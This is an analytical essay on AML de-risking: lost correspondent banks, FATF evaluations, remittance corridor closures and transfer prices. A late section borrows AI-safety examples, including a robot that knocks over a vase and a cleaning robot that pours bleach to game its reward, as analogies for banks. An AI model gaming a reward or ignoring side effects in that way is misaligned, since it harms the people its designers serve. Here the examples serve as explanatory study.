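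If unaffected exporters took over the customers that affected firms lost, the gap between the two groups would also overstate the country's loss. The 2023 version found little sign of this. Unaffected firms became slightly less likely to export when more firms in their industry had been affected, perhaps because the firms supplied one another. Affected firms did better when many others in their industry were also affected, possibly because foreign buyers then had fewer alternative suppliers in the country.

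The comparison also doesn't depend on why the correspondent left. Borchert and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to stricter enforcement of financial-crime law, but an exporter whose bank can no longer process a letter of credit loses the sale whether the correspondent feared a fine or found the business unprofitable. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence that losing correspondents hurts exporters than that AML rules hurt them.

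Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, reaches a compatible result from national trade figures. She finds that stricter international financial rules after the 2008 crisis were associated with lower exports from countries that depended on trade finance. Those rules covered banking in general, so the share due to AML is again uncertain.

### Trade, investment and detection after FATF evaluations

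Evidence about lost payments and exports covers only the costs of AML policy. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, also looked for benefits. They used the FATF's timetable, under which the FATF evaluates each country about once every ten years and reassesses it three years later. The FATF sets the order at the start of each round, so a sudden rise or fall in a country's trade does not bring its evaluation forward. More than 85% of the improvement in countries' AML ratings occurs during the three years of assessment.

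For each country evaluated in the round that ran from 2014 to 2024, Fracassi and colleagues selected five others with similar income, population and earlier ratings. These had no evaluation of their own from two years before to four years after that country's evaluation. The main results are:

| Outcome | Change after an evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Trade with other countries | −3.7% on average over four years |
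| Foreign direct investment | +8.1% on average over four years |
| Detected money laundering cases | +31% |
| Drug trafficking, human trafficking and fraud | No measurable change |

In a separate and apparently newer abstract, Fracassi and colleagues put the increase in detected cases at 37%.

Trade changed little at first, then fell to 10% below its earlier level by the third and fourth years. That delay makes sense if governments tighten their rules gradually after the first report. It also complicates the comparison. A country evaluated in 2018 is compared only with countries that were not evaluated between 2016 and 2022, but nearly every country was evaluated at some point in the round. If a comparison country was evaluated in 2015, its own trade would probably have been falling in 2018 and 2019, and the study would underestimate the effect.

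Some of the lost trade may never have involved real goods. Suppose a company ships machinery worth $1 million but invoices a foreign partner for $1.5 million, so that $500,000 of criminal money looks like payment for exports. If a bank stops the scheme, recorded exports fall by $500,000 even though the company ships the same machinery. Fracassi and colleagues found that most of the decline was in types of goods suited to such schemes, and that exports fell more than imports. But honest firms that trade in those goods face the extra checks too, so the pattern cannot show how much of the lost trade was fraudulent.

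Bensassi and Raz (2025), in *Combating trade-related fraud*, tried to measure the fraud more directly in 16 countries in eastern and southern Africa by comparing trading partners' records. If one country records $100 million of exports to another, but the other records only $80 million of imports from it, the gap may be a sign of false invoices. They found that adopting the FATF's 2012 standards was associated with a 15.3% reduction in fraud measured this way. The reduction was largest where the state was capable and corruption was low. Gaps also arise from shipping costs and poor record-keeping, so better customs statistics could account for some of the reduction.

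The trade loss was smaller when an evaluated country's trading partner already had stronger AML controls. Fracassi and colleagues suggest that similar rules on both sides reduce the work of checking a transaction. A country that matches the rules of its main customers may therefore lose less trade than one that tightens its rules before they do.

The rise in direct investment fits their view that companies planning to own a factory for decades value a cleaner financial system. The 8% gain in investment and the 4% loss in trade can't be compared directly because they apply to different amounts. For a country with $50 billion of trade and $5 billion of direct investment, the trade loss would be $2 billion and the investment gain $400 million. Lost trade also doesn't equal lost income, since much of an export's price may pay for imported materials.

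The increase in detected cases is hard to interpret. If authorities go from finding 100 cases a year to finding 137, they may have become better at catching launderers, or there may be more laundering to find. An evaluated government also has an incentive to open and record more cases, because the FATF grades how effectively countries enforce their laws. The lack of a measurable change in other crimes doesn't show which explanation is right. Fracassi and colleagues caution that crime data is noisy, that four years may be too short, and that better controls could deter crime while also exposing more of it.

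Even if all the extra cases were real successes, they would result from the whole set of reforms that follows an evaluation, including new laws and more police work, so none can be credited to de-risking in particular. Closing a suspect's account may even make detection harder, because the bank can no longer see the suspect's payments.

### Why the results differ

These studies start at different points in the chain from AML rules to lost access, and they measure different outcomes.

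| Study | What changes | What might follow | Link tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collin and colleagues | The FATF lists a country | Fewer payments | Official warning to payments |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The FATF lists a country | Fewer deposits, less portfolio investment | Official warning to investment |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | The FATF publishes a listing | Less money coming in | Official warning to financial flows |
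| Borchert and colleagues | A local bank loses a correspondent | Lower exports, revenue and employment | Lost account to lost business |
| Fracassi and colleagues | The FATF evaluates a country | Changes in trade, investment and detection | AML reform as a whole |

The 57% fall in exports and the 4% fall in trade can both be right, because the larger figure applies only to firms whose main bank lost a correspondent. If such firms produced a tenth of a country's exports, a 57% loss would reduce the national total by 5.7%, or by less if other firms exported more.

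The opposite results for investment can also be partly reconciled. Many countries go through an evaluation without joining the grey list, and the FATF lists those whose reforms it considers inadequate. Lagarda and Verastegui measured all kinds of capital inflow in the few quarters around the bad news, while Fracassi and colleagues measured direct investment over four years, during which most countries improved their rules. A country could lose bank funding in the year of its listing and still attract more direct investment later.

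Multiplying these results together would not give the total effect of AML enforcement, because a grey-listing can delay payments without ending any correspondent relationship, and a correspondent bank can leave a country that was never listed. None of the comparisons starts from screening alerts or shows how many accounts banks closed because of them.

Part of the work by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues tries to connect enforcement directly with trade. *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe* covers 17 emerging European economies and treats BNP Paribas's fine in June 2014 as the moment when American enforcement tightened. It compares the year before the fine with the year after. Export growth was 6 to 8 percentage points lower in countries that lost many correspondents than in those that lost few or none. A later column by Borchert and De Haas put the gap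 at 8 points for exports and 24 points for imports. A larger effect on imports is plausible, because firms in poorer countries often need a letter of credit before a supplier in a richer country will ship to them.

But Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Russia and Western countries imposed sanctions on each other, and the rouble and the price of oil collapsed in the second half of the year. Countries that sold a lot to Russia or Ukraine would have lost exports even if their correspondent banks had stayed, and banks may have left some of them for the same reason. Borchert and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than their comparison of firms.

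## What happened to remittance corridors

Few banks will give a money transfer operator the account it needs to send money abroad, and on some routes most operators have depended on the same bank.

### One account behind many senders

In 2013 Somalia had hardly any banks, so money from Britain went through Dubai. *Safer Corridors Rapid Assessment* (2013), a study for the British government by the consultancy Beechwood International, describes the route. If 1,000 people in London each give $200 to one operator's agents, the operator pays the cash into its bank, which wires $200,000 to a clearing house in Dubai. There the money pays for goods that a Somali trader is importing. The trader hands over the same value in Somalia, and the operator's agents there use it to pay the families. If the bank closes the operator's account, the wire to Dubai stops for all 1,000 senders.

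An operator without a bank account can become the agent of a larger operator, or pay a wholesale currency firm to send the money. Both options add a middleman and fail if the middleman's bank objects. Beechwood counted 17 companies that sent money from Britain to Somalia. The 12 smallest had no bank accounts, and most had worked through middlemen for some time. The other five had accounts, all at Barclays.

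Barclays had become so important partly because other banks had left. HSBC closed operators' accounts after a review that it linked to its 2012 settlement with American authorities. This made Barclays the largest bank for such firms in Britain, which led it to review its own exposure. In *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries*, a 2015 report for the Center for Global Development, Lowery and Ramachandran point out that each exit leaves the remaining banks with more of the compliance burden, which makes the next exit more likely.

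### Barclays and Dahabshiil

In May 2013 Barclays gave its customers in the sector 60 days' notice that it would close their accounts. FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures* reports that about 250 businesses were affected, some 80 of them in remittances, while Lowery and Ramachandran count more than 140 remittance firms. One was Dahabshiil, the largest operator serving Somalis abroad, which had been a Barclays customer for 15 years.

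Barclays argued that some operators lacked the checks needed to spot crime reliably. It added that it "could be punished by our regulators and potentially fined", and pointed to the penalties other global banks had received. Barclays thus publicly cited the expected-penalty term of the exit rule. According to Lowery and Ramachandran, it also applied a size test, closing only the accounts of operators with less than £10 million in net tangible assets. Size is poor evidence of how well a firm checks its customers. Of the five Somali operators with accounts, only WorldRemit received no notice. It operated online, took no cash, and served only Somaliland in the north.

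The bank's concern had some basis. British police estimated that criminals laundered up to £1.5 billion a year through money service businesses, and al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group under sanctions, had received money through such businesses. But the known sums were small. In one British case, two brothers admitted sending £3,000 over time. American prosecutors charged two women with sending more than ten payments of $250 to $1,195. Payments of this size look like family support, so a monitoring rule based on amounts would be little use. Beechwood also found that the Somali route had rarely appeared in investigations of ordinary criminal laundering.

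Dahabshiil sued under competition law, arguing that Barclays dominated the market in banking services for money transfer firms and was abusing that position. On 5 November 2013 the High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial, according to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013). The judge ruled only that there was a serious case to try, not that Barclays had broken the law. Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* (2013) reports that he thought compensation after a trial would be inadequate because the firms that sued had been unable to get comparable services from another bank.

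The two sides then settled, and the case did not establish a right to an account. Under the settlement, Barclays kept Dahabshiil's account open for a transition period while the company made other arrangements, according to Retail Banker International's *Barclays UK agrees deal on Somali remittances*. By autumn 2014 Barclays had left the remittance business completely.

Many people had predicted a disaster. Dahabshiil (2013) warned that Somalis could lose $1.2 billion a year, nearly $500 million of it from Britain. It quoted a researcher at the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, who feared consequences worse than the 2011 famine. Aid agencies also worried about their own work, because all those that answered Beechwood's survey used Somali operators to move money.

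Beechwood expected the money to keep flowing in the short to medium term, based on what had happened after earlier closures. When the United States closed the Somali operator al-Barakaat after the attacks of September 2001, al-Barakaat's agents joined the next largest firm. Agents of Qaran Express, another failed operator, had since moved to a competitor too.

This forecast was more accurate than the warnings. The UK Government's *UK–Somalia Safer Corridor Initiative* (2015) records that officials feared a collapse of the route in late 2014 and prepared an emergency scheme, but never had to use it. By October 2015 they had found no evidence of an interruption. They inspected operators more often, with 1,400 visits in 2014, and tried to reassure the banks, but did not make any bank take customers back.

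However, the government published no monthly transfer totals with this finding, and it had a reason to sound reassuring. A 10% fall in transfers might not have been as obvious as a collapse, but it could still mean missed meals or unpaid school fees for a family living on remittances.

Lowery and Ramachandran looked for damage to the British market in the official register of payment firms. The numbers of firms and agents stayed close to their earlier trends. Competition, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen agents worked for different operators, fell very slightly. But the register does not show which firms had lost their bank accounts, or the higher costs of an operator that could have kept its name and agents while paying a middleman for access.

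### The American bank that closed its Somali accounts

In 2011 Sunrise Community Banks, then the largest provider of banking services for money transfers from the United States to Somalia, decided to close all its accounts for such transfers. By early 2015 Merchants Bank of California was handling an estimated 60% to 80% of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, according to MFW4A's *US bank ends Somali money transfers* (2015).

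In June 2014 Merchants signed an order from its regulator, the OCC, over its AML compliance. The OCC wanted the bank to find out more about where the money it wired came from and went, as the Los Angeles Times' *Money transfers cut off to Somalia* (2015) explains. Merchants warned its Somali clients that it would close their accounts at the end of September, then told about ten firms that they could stay, according to American Banker's *Calif. Bank Reverses Course on Somali Money Transfers*. In late January 2015 it reversed its decision again, writing to the firms that it could not "in good faith meet the obligations" of the order. American Banker's *Calif. Bank's Decision Imperils U.S.-Somalia Money Pipeline* gives the closing date as 6 February, ten days after the letter.

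The OCC replied that it had placed no restrictions on transfers to Somalia and did not encourage banks to drop whole categories of customers. This is compatible with the bank's explanation. The order did not ban the business, but having to trace money through Dubai to a country where many people had no identity documents would have been expensive and could have made the accounts unprofitable.

In 2017 the OCC fined Merchants $1 million for violating the 2014 order and an earlier one from 2010, and found faults in all the main parts of the bank's AML programme (OCC, 2017). Merchants is therefore a poor example of a well-run bank frightened by an unreasonable regulator. The Somali firms lost their accounts partly because of weaknesses in the bank's own controls, regardless of how good the firms' controls were.

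There is no good measure of what happened to the transfers. Lowery and Ramachandran cite press reports from May 2015 that money was still reaching Somalia, some of it in suitcases. The World Bank began collecting prices for this route only in the second quarter of 2015, just after the closures, so its data include no earlier prices for comparison.

### The Pacific and the Caribbean

Most Pacific island nations get the largest share of their remittances from Australia. In 2015 Westpac, one of Australia's four largest banks, closed the accounts of all its remittance firms. Lowery and Ramachandran report anecdotal evidence that the other three had also closed many accounts or left the business. In a 2013 survey of 26 Australian operators, over 70% reported an account closed or threatened with closure. The sample is small and may overrepresent firms with a complaint.

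KlickEx, a digital transfer firm in the Pacific, lost all 37 of its bank accounts in about a year and a half, according to Euromoney's *Africa*. It had no known history of trouble with launderers. About 20 of the accounts were at HSBC, and KlickEx had opened them for a planned expansion into Africa, which it then postponed. It kept operating in the Pacific by flying or shipping millions of dollars in cash every day. Its customers could still send money, but the new method was more dangerous, more expensive and harder for the authorities to track.

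In the Caribbean, the main difficulty was that local banks lost their correspondent banks. Some countries also feared that domestic banks would close customers' accounts. After reports that banks might do so in Trinidad and Tobago, the central bank told them to judge clients individually. The average price of sending money to Latin America and the Caribbean rose from 5.9% in 2017 to 6.3% in 2018, according to World Bank figures. But that average includes Mexico and other large markets, so the price for a small island could be higher or lower.

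Remittance corridors were vulnerable at different points. In the Somali corridor, it was the money transfer operator's account in the sending country, because Somalia had few banks. A Caribbean bank could lose its foreign correspondents even while operators in Miami or London kept their accounts. Opening new accounts for operators would have helped the Somali corridor but would not have given the Caribbean bank a new correspondent.

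### How Vanuatu's payments grew

Vanuatu lost 57.8% of its correspondents between 2011 and 2019, but its payment messages grew by 44.8% in number and 65.4% in value. The value per correspondent therefore almost quadrupled (1.654 / 0.422 = 3.9). The count of correspondents doesn't reflect this growth because it treats a correspondent that handles one payment a month the same as one that handles thousands. Part of the growth may be double counting caused by longer payment chains.

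Some people in Vanuatu may still have lost service, because company payments, aid and tourism receipts can be far larger than family transfers and can hide their decline in the total. In a hypothetical country with $100 million of payments, $2 million might be remittances. If all the remittances disappeared and the other payments grew by just under 69%, the total would still rise by 65.4%.

The number of messages is no better a guide. Operators pool their customers' money, so the count could fall by only one when a thousand families lose their transfers. It would also exclude the cash that KlickEx flew between islands.

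National averages can also hide worsening access in parts of a country. If the main town gains a cheap phone-based transfer service while the only agent on an outer island closes, the national figures for price and volume may both improve. Families on that island would then have to pay for a boat trip to collect their money, and price surveys don't include the fare.

The same problem can exaggerate the harm. The Caribbean offshore centres where payments fell handle large sums for companies and investors, and that money can leave without any family losing a remittance. To find out what happened to families, a researcher would need data on small transfers by island or district, including places where transfer services had ended.

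### Falling prices

The average price of sending money home has fallen, according to World Bank figures:

| Date | Average price | Price of sending $200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | about 9% | about $18 |
| 2019 | just over 6.9% | about $14 |
| Early 2025 | 6.5% | $13 |

The price of sending money fell by about two percentage points in the eight years to 2019, but by less than half a point in the next five or six. In 2009 the G8 group of rich countries set a target of 5% within five years, and the world average was still above that in 2025. South Asia, the cheapest region to send money to, was slightly below the target at 4.8%, as Smets notes.

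These figures show that account closures did not produce a general rise in prices, but we can't tell from them what prices would have been without the closures, because new online firms were entering the market in the same years. Competition from these firms could by itself have cut the price from 9% to the 6.9% that the World Bank found in 2019. It could also have cut the price to 6%, with closures adding 0.9 points.

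The recorded average price can fall when a remittance service closes. The World Bank's researchers pose as customers and record the prices on offer, not what people pay. For example, if three services on a route charge 4%, 6% and 11%, the average is 7%. If the most expensive one closes, the average drops to 5%, even though the closed service may have been the only one with an agent near the recipient.

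Prices on the British route to Somalia were initially low, averaging 5.14% according to the UK Government, compared with 7.28% for South Asia and Latin America. Beechwood expected the loss of accounts to raise prices on the Somali route, because one firm already had 40% to 60% of the market, depending on the location, and would face fewer competitors.

Some evidence links poor access to banks with higher prices. Lowery and Ramachandran found that in the four years before their report, sending money to countries with high laundering risk cost over one percentage point more than sending it to low-risk countries. They caution that risky countries may be expensive for other reasons. Smets cites research showing that transaction costs are higher where access to correspondent banks is more limited. This may be because the remaining banks can charge more, but small and remote markets tend to have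 both few correspondents and high costs.

### Laundering risk and the price of a transfer

Stebunovs (2025), in *Clean Money, High Costs?*, used individual price quotes to study the effect of laundering risk. The data covers over 100 countries from 2012 to 2023 and contains 304,517 prices for sending $200 or $500. The risk measure is an index from the Basel Institute on Governance, which scores each country from 0 to 10. Stebunovs, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated an equation that, leaving out the adjustment for the amount sent, is

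price = a + b × risk in sending country + c × risk in receiving country + provider + corridor + error.

The provider and corridor terms adjust for lasting differences between firms and between routes. The estimate of b is 0.66, so a one-point rise in the sending country's score raises the price by 0.66 percentage points, or $1.32 on a $200 transfer. The estimate of c is 0.17, so the same rise in the receiving country's score adds 34 cents.

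Risk in the sending country matters more than risk in the receiving country, even though receiving countries have higher risk scores. Stebunovs attributes this to enforcement. Sending countries are mostly rich and enforce their laws strictly, so an operator there has to pay for checks in proportion to the risk. Where enforcement is weak, an operator can get by with few checks, whatever the risk.

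To test this, Stebunovs compared countries in the bottom quarter of an index of the rule of law with the rest. The table gives the estimated effect of stronger enforcement on the price, in percentage points, at three levels of laundering risk:

| Stronger enforcement in the | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending country | −0.46 | −0.07 | +0.42 |
| Receiving country | −0.13 | +0.02 | +0.25 |

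Stebunovs interprets this as the result of two opposing effects. Good law enforcement makes business safer and more predictable, which lowers prices everywhere. It also makes operators price each route according to its own risk, whereas customers on safe routes might otherwise have paid part of the cost of risky ones. Stebunovs concludes that stronger enforcement lowers prices for most countries. The table supports this only weakly, because the effect is close to zero at the middle level of risk. For receiving countries, the estimates imply that stronger enforcement starts to raise prices at a risk score of about 5.7, slightly below the median of 5.8.

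Stebunovs also attributes about a third of the fall in prices over the decade to lower laundering risk. The average price fell by 1.85 points between 2012–13 and 2022–23, and multiplying the changes in the risk scores by b and c gives 0.62 points. But the equation has no term for the year, so anything that made transfers cheaper everywhere while the scores were falling, such as the spread of phone apps, could appear as an effect of lower risk. A simple way to test this would be to add a term for each year and see how much of the 0.62 points remains.

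A general trend less easily explains the differences between types of firm. Money transfer operators' prices rose with risk, and the effect was strongest for firms based in the United States, which has imposed the largest penalties. Banks' prices had no significant link with risk. Banks also charged 3.78 percentage points more than operators for a $200 transfer on the same routes. A sender who had to switch from an operator to a bank would pay about $7.56 more on average, even if neither firm changed its price.

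Sending money to a grey-listed country cost 0.33 points less than sending it to an unlisted one if the listed country had committed to reform, and 0.57 points more if it had made no credible commitment. Stebunovs suggests that operators treat a promise of reform as a sign of lower future risk. The result could also reflect other differences between governments that cooperate and those that do not. The lower prices are surprising given the evidence that listing reduces inflows, but the two can occur together because the study covers the prices of existing services, while Lagarda and Verastegui measured total flows of money.

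The study cannot measure the harm from closures because a firm that has lost its bank account no longer quotes a price. In 2023, sending money from the United States to high-risk countries cost only 0.14 percentage points more than sending it to low-risk ones. Operators may have learned to handle the risk cheaply, or the most expensive services may have disappeared.

Stebunovs regards higher prices for risky countries as efficient because they reflect the cost of the risk. This is reasonable if the transfer itself is risky. But the index scores a whole country on factors such as corruption and organised crime, so a nurse who sends $200 to her mother pays more because of conditions that neither of them can change.

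### Cash, informal networks and stablecoins

When a formal route becomes expensive or closes, some people send money by other means, such as giving cash to a traveller or using an informal network, often known as hawala. In these networks, agents in two countries pay out on each other's behalf and settle the difference later.

Informal transfer methods were common before the closures. In a 2008 survey, 21% of Somalis interviewed in Britain used them. Lowery and Ramachandran also cite data from Pakistan, where at least half of households got their remittances through informal agents or returning migrants. High informal use today would therefore not be evidence that de-risking caused it. In a Commonwealth survey described by Euromoney, some members on every continent said informal flows had grown because of new AML rules. The officials were reporting impressions and gave no amounts.

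Evidence about how senders choose between routes makes some switching likely. In a survey of 77 central banks in countries that receive remittances, cost was the most commonly named barrier to formal transfers. Research on migrants in the Netherlands found that the low price of informal channels strongly influenced their choice. Credit can matter too, as Somalis in Beechwood's workshops valued operators that would send money in an emergency and let the customer pay later, which a mobile payment service would not do.

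Firms can go underground too. Industry bodies told Lowery and Ramachandran that some operators hid the nature of their business from their banks to keep their accounts. Beechwood describes a launderer who failed the official test for running a transfer business, then had friends and relatives set up trading companies. He used their accounts to pay in criminal cash and closed each one after a short time. The group did this more than 15 times and laundered over £20 million. British police thought the method was becoming more common as banks dropped operators. A bank would find it hard to tell an honest operator that hides its business from a launderer like this one, so account closures may make the monitoring software's task harder.

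Stablecoins could in theory let a sender avoid the operator's bank, but someone still has to turn cash into tokens and back. In the United States, the GENIUS Act makes stablecoin issuers subject to the Bank Secrecy Act, and crypto exchanges must register and run AML programmes. Stebunovs expects such firms to eventually charge more on risky routes, as operators do, but the study has no data on stablecoin transfers. Smets doubts that stablecoins are a sound basis for payments at all.

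Two recent American measures also affect people who send cash, although neither involves closing accounts. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered transfer firms and similar businesses in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. It later raised the threshold to $1,000. A law passed in July 2025 taxes money sent abroad at 1% from January 2026 if the sender pays with cash, a money order or a cashier's cheque. Transfers from an American bank account or card are exempt.

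The FinCEN order is an AML rule that could raise operators' costs, while the tax adds $2 to a $200 cash transfer regardless of risk. Researchers could separate their effects by place and date. Paying the tax could not explain a fall in cash transfers near the border in the summer of 2025, and a fall that began in January 2026 in a city far from the border would be hard to attribute to the order. Stricter immigration enforcement in both years complicates the comparison, because some migrants may have stayed away from the shops that send money. The tax also makes losing a bank account more expensive, since a migrant who can no longer pay from an account may have to use cash and pay it.

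## Does the case fit the pattern of an optimizer that shifts costs?

A sender who pays more because an operator lost its account does not appear in the calculation that led the bank to close it. Under the exit rule, the bank keeps the set of clients for which the sum of

R − D − nk − pF

is largest. R is a client's revenue, D the cost of due diligence, nk the cost of handling its alerts and pF the expected penalty.

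The operator's customers affect this sum only through the fees the operator pays. Their families abroad affect it even less, since they deal with a foreign paying firm. The sum also leaves out how useful the bank's reports are to the police. Banks generally get little feedback on the reports they file, as Jensen and Iosifidis note. A report that is key to solving a trafficking case is therefore worth about the same to the bank as one that nobody reads, because both protect it from a penalty for failing to report.

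A bank's cost calculation crudely includes the harm done by laundering, because the authorities fine banks for letting it through. The authorities rarely make a bank pay for dropping honest customers, so the calculation leaves out those customers' losses.

### The software and the bank

This case involves two optimizers. One is the screening software, which its developers tune to a target, such as the F1 score OCBC used to set its threshold. The other is the bank, which chooses that target, decides how many reviewers to hire, and closes accounts.

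Neither target includes the customer's loss. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025), which proposes a learned model for scoring customer risk, lists lost legitimate customers among the costs of poor detection, along with penalties, wasted investigations and damage to reputation, but it counts them as a loss of "relationship value", which is value to the bank. If a customer earns the bank $30 a year and would lose $2,000 a year without an account, this measure includes only the $30.

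Better software often helps customers, because false alerts cost the bank money too. The bank's interests diverge from a customer's when it can save more by dropping the customer than by screening them well.

### Side effects and misleading measures

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. They call this a negative side effect. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a very small gain. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but probably can't list everything else the robot might break.

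A closed account resembles the vase. The bank doesn't want to hurt the operator's customers, and gains nothing from their losses as such.

Defensive reporting is a different failure, closer to what Amodei and colleagues discuss under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. In their example, a designer rewards a cleaning robot for using cleaning supplies, since clean offices normally use more of them, and the robot may then pour bleach down the drain to earn the reward. Takáts describes a similar loss of information when heavy fines produce too many reports, though Gara and colleagues found that inspections in Italy did not have this effect.

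Later theory suggests that even a small reward for the wrong thing can matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can stay at an intermediate step or go on to the real goal, after which it must wait a long time before it can score again. If the goal gives a reward of 100 once every 50 rounds, an average of 2 per round, and the designer mistakenly gives 5 per round for staying at the intermediate step, the agent earns more by staying and never goes on to the goal. A supervisor who gave banks credit for filing reports, whatever came of them, would risk the same result.

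### When an incomplete objective makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent them all from rising forever. The person gives a robot a fixed objective that covers only some of these attributes, and the robot maximizes that objective as far as it can.

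Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, and a minimum of zero for each attribute, this happens:

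| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system is useful at first because a little capacity adds seven times as much to the total through revenue as through diversity. Partway, the two are equal, and after that the loss in diversity outweighs each gain in revenue. The system continues because its own score is still rising, from 10 to 14.1.

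Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles at some state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. Their second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for disaster, which means that for any incomplete objective and any level of total value, however low, the robot will end at or below that level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that for every level of total value, the set of possible states at or above that level is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

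They also prove that two changes can help. If the robot keeps the attributes its objective omits constant, gains on that objective are real gains. If the designer regularly updates the objective to cover whatever matters most at that point, and the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing, the total can keep rising for a while.

Some of the assumptions fit banks well. A bank's objective is plainly incomplete. It is also fairly stable, because the authorities' frequent revisions to their guidance have mostly not made banks pay for their customers' losses. Resources are limited too, at least when a bank is short of reviewers, though better software can ease that limit, as it did at OCBC.

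The first theorem fits the case less well. It assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always allows the robot to get more of what it optimizes for. But cutting off most customers would reduce a bank's profit, because the bank earns money from them only while they have an account. A profit-seeking bank has no reason to drive everyone's access to the minimum. It drops only the customers who cost more than they bring in, which is consistent with the low overall rate of closures in Britain.

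How bad the minimum is depends on the customer. Someone who can walk to another operator loses little, while an exporter whose bank can no longer handle letters of credit may lose the business. So the theorem's conclusion that losses have no limit better describes the few customers who fail the exit rule everywhere, and does not apply to banking in general.

### The account with the customers' losses included

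The hypothetical money transfer operator from the earlier section initially lost its bank $15,000 a year. Suppose it serves 5,000 people who each send $200 a month, or $12 million a year in total. If the bank closes the account and the operator's customers have to use services that cost two percentage points more, they pay an extra $4 per transfer. That adds up to $240,000 a year, 16 times what the bank saves.

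The result does not depend much on the two points. The bank loses 25 cents per transfer, so the senders lose more than the bank saves if closure raises their costs by more than that. But part of the $240,000 may be extra profit for the firms they move to, in which case society loses less than the senders do.

The sum is still incomplete, because closing the account may stop some laundering. That benefit is roughly

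m × h × (1 − s) − v,

where m is the criminal money that passes through the account in a year, h is the harm per dollar laundered, s is the share that launderers manage to send another way, and v is the value of the reports that the police no longer receive.

The bank's $15,000 loss includes $10,000 of expected penalty. The penalty stands in for the harm from laundering, so counting both would count that harm twice. Without the penalty, closure saves the bank $5,000. If the whole $240,000 is a real cost, closure is worthwhile only if it reduces the harm from laundering by more than $235,000. Suppose each laundered dollar does a dollar of harm, half the criminal money is sent another way, and the lost reports were worthless. Closure would then be worthwhile only if more than $470,000, or 3.9% of everything the customers send, were criminal money. If the money pays for terrorist attacks and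 each dollar does $100 of harm, the threshold falls to $4,700.

Nobody knows these quantities well, but there is some evidence that s is above zero. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, studied what happened in the United States after Caribbean financial havens tightened their rules. Business activity rose in US counties with financial links to those havens, especially among small firms and in sectors prone to laundering. The researchers interpret this as launderers setting up front companies. A study of the whole system, co-led by the criminologist Peter Reuter, found no evidence that laundering has declined since 1989, according to the University of Maryland's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. The rules may still have some benefit, since laundering might have grown faster without them.

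A bank could therefore be right to close the account, but it can't determine that from its own calculation, which leaves out both the $240,000 and the benefit of stopping the crime.

### Three predictions

If banks follow the exit rule, exits should rise with penalties even when crime does not. A larger F makes every client with some risk less attractive, just as a higher p made the invented account unprofitable again.

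The closest test is *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026), which compares American counties designated by the government as drug trafficking areas with other counties, before and after enforcement tightened in 2012. Small banks withdrew from the designated counties relative to others, while large banks expanded there. Ağca and colleagues found no effect on local crime, so a change in crime probably doesn't explain the shift. But tighter enforcement also raised compliance costs, which they cite as averaging 0.83% of assets at small banks and 0.08% at large ones, so the study can't isolate the effect of fear of fines. One border bank did describe that fear, telling GAO that it could have done a lot of business in one border town but stayed away because a penalty might have closed the whole bank. Evidence from correspondent banking is weaker, since dollar links fell only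 slightly more than euro links.

The second prediction is that banks should mostly drop clients who bring in little revenue or have little power to contest a closure. The revenue part follows from the rule. Power matters because a client who can sue or get a minister's attention makes closure more expensive. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking names three groups as acutely affected, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*: small and medium-sized money service businesses, non-profits working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks with few correspondent transactions. Two of the three are small by definition. The evidence on power is mostly anecdotal and mixed. Dahabshiil won extra time by going to court, but British expatriates also lost accounts, even though they are able to make themselves heard.

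More accurate detection should not reliably fix the problem, because it lowers the cost of alerts and may lower p, but leaves most of the due diligence in place. If a client brings in $12,000 a year and costs $15,000 to check, the bank will drop it even if the software never raises a false alert. Banks' stated reasons are consistent with this. Among border banks that limited or refused accounts for high-risk types of business, GAO estimates that 88% did so partly because the type fell outside their risk tolerance. One bank that had stopped serving money services businesses said they brought high risk and "very little reward", and that it wanted to be in good standing with its regulator. A more accurate alert about one operator would not have changed those reasons. However, 69% also cited an inability to manage the risk, for example because they lacked staff, and better software could help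 some of those banks. A direct test would compare a bank's exits before and after a software upgrade.

This evidence does not sharply separate the AML explanation from the commercial one, because a bank under no AML rules would also drop small, unprofitable clients. Only the first prediction depends on penalties, and support for it is mixed.

### Objections to the comparison

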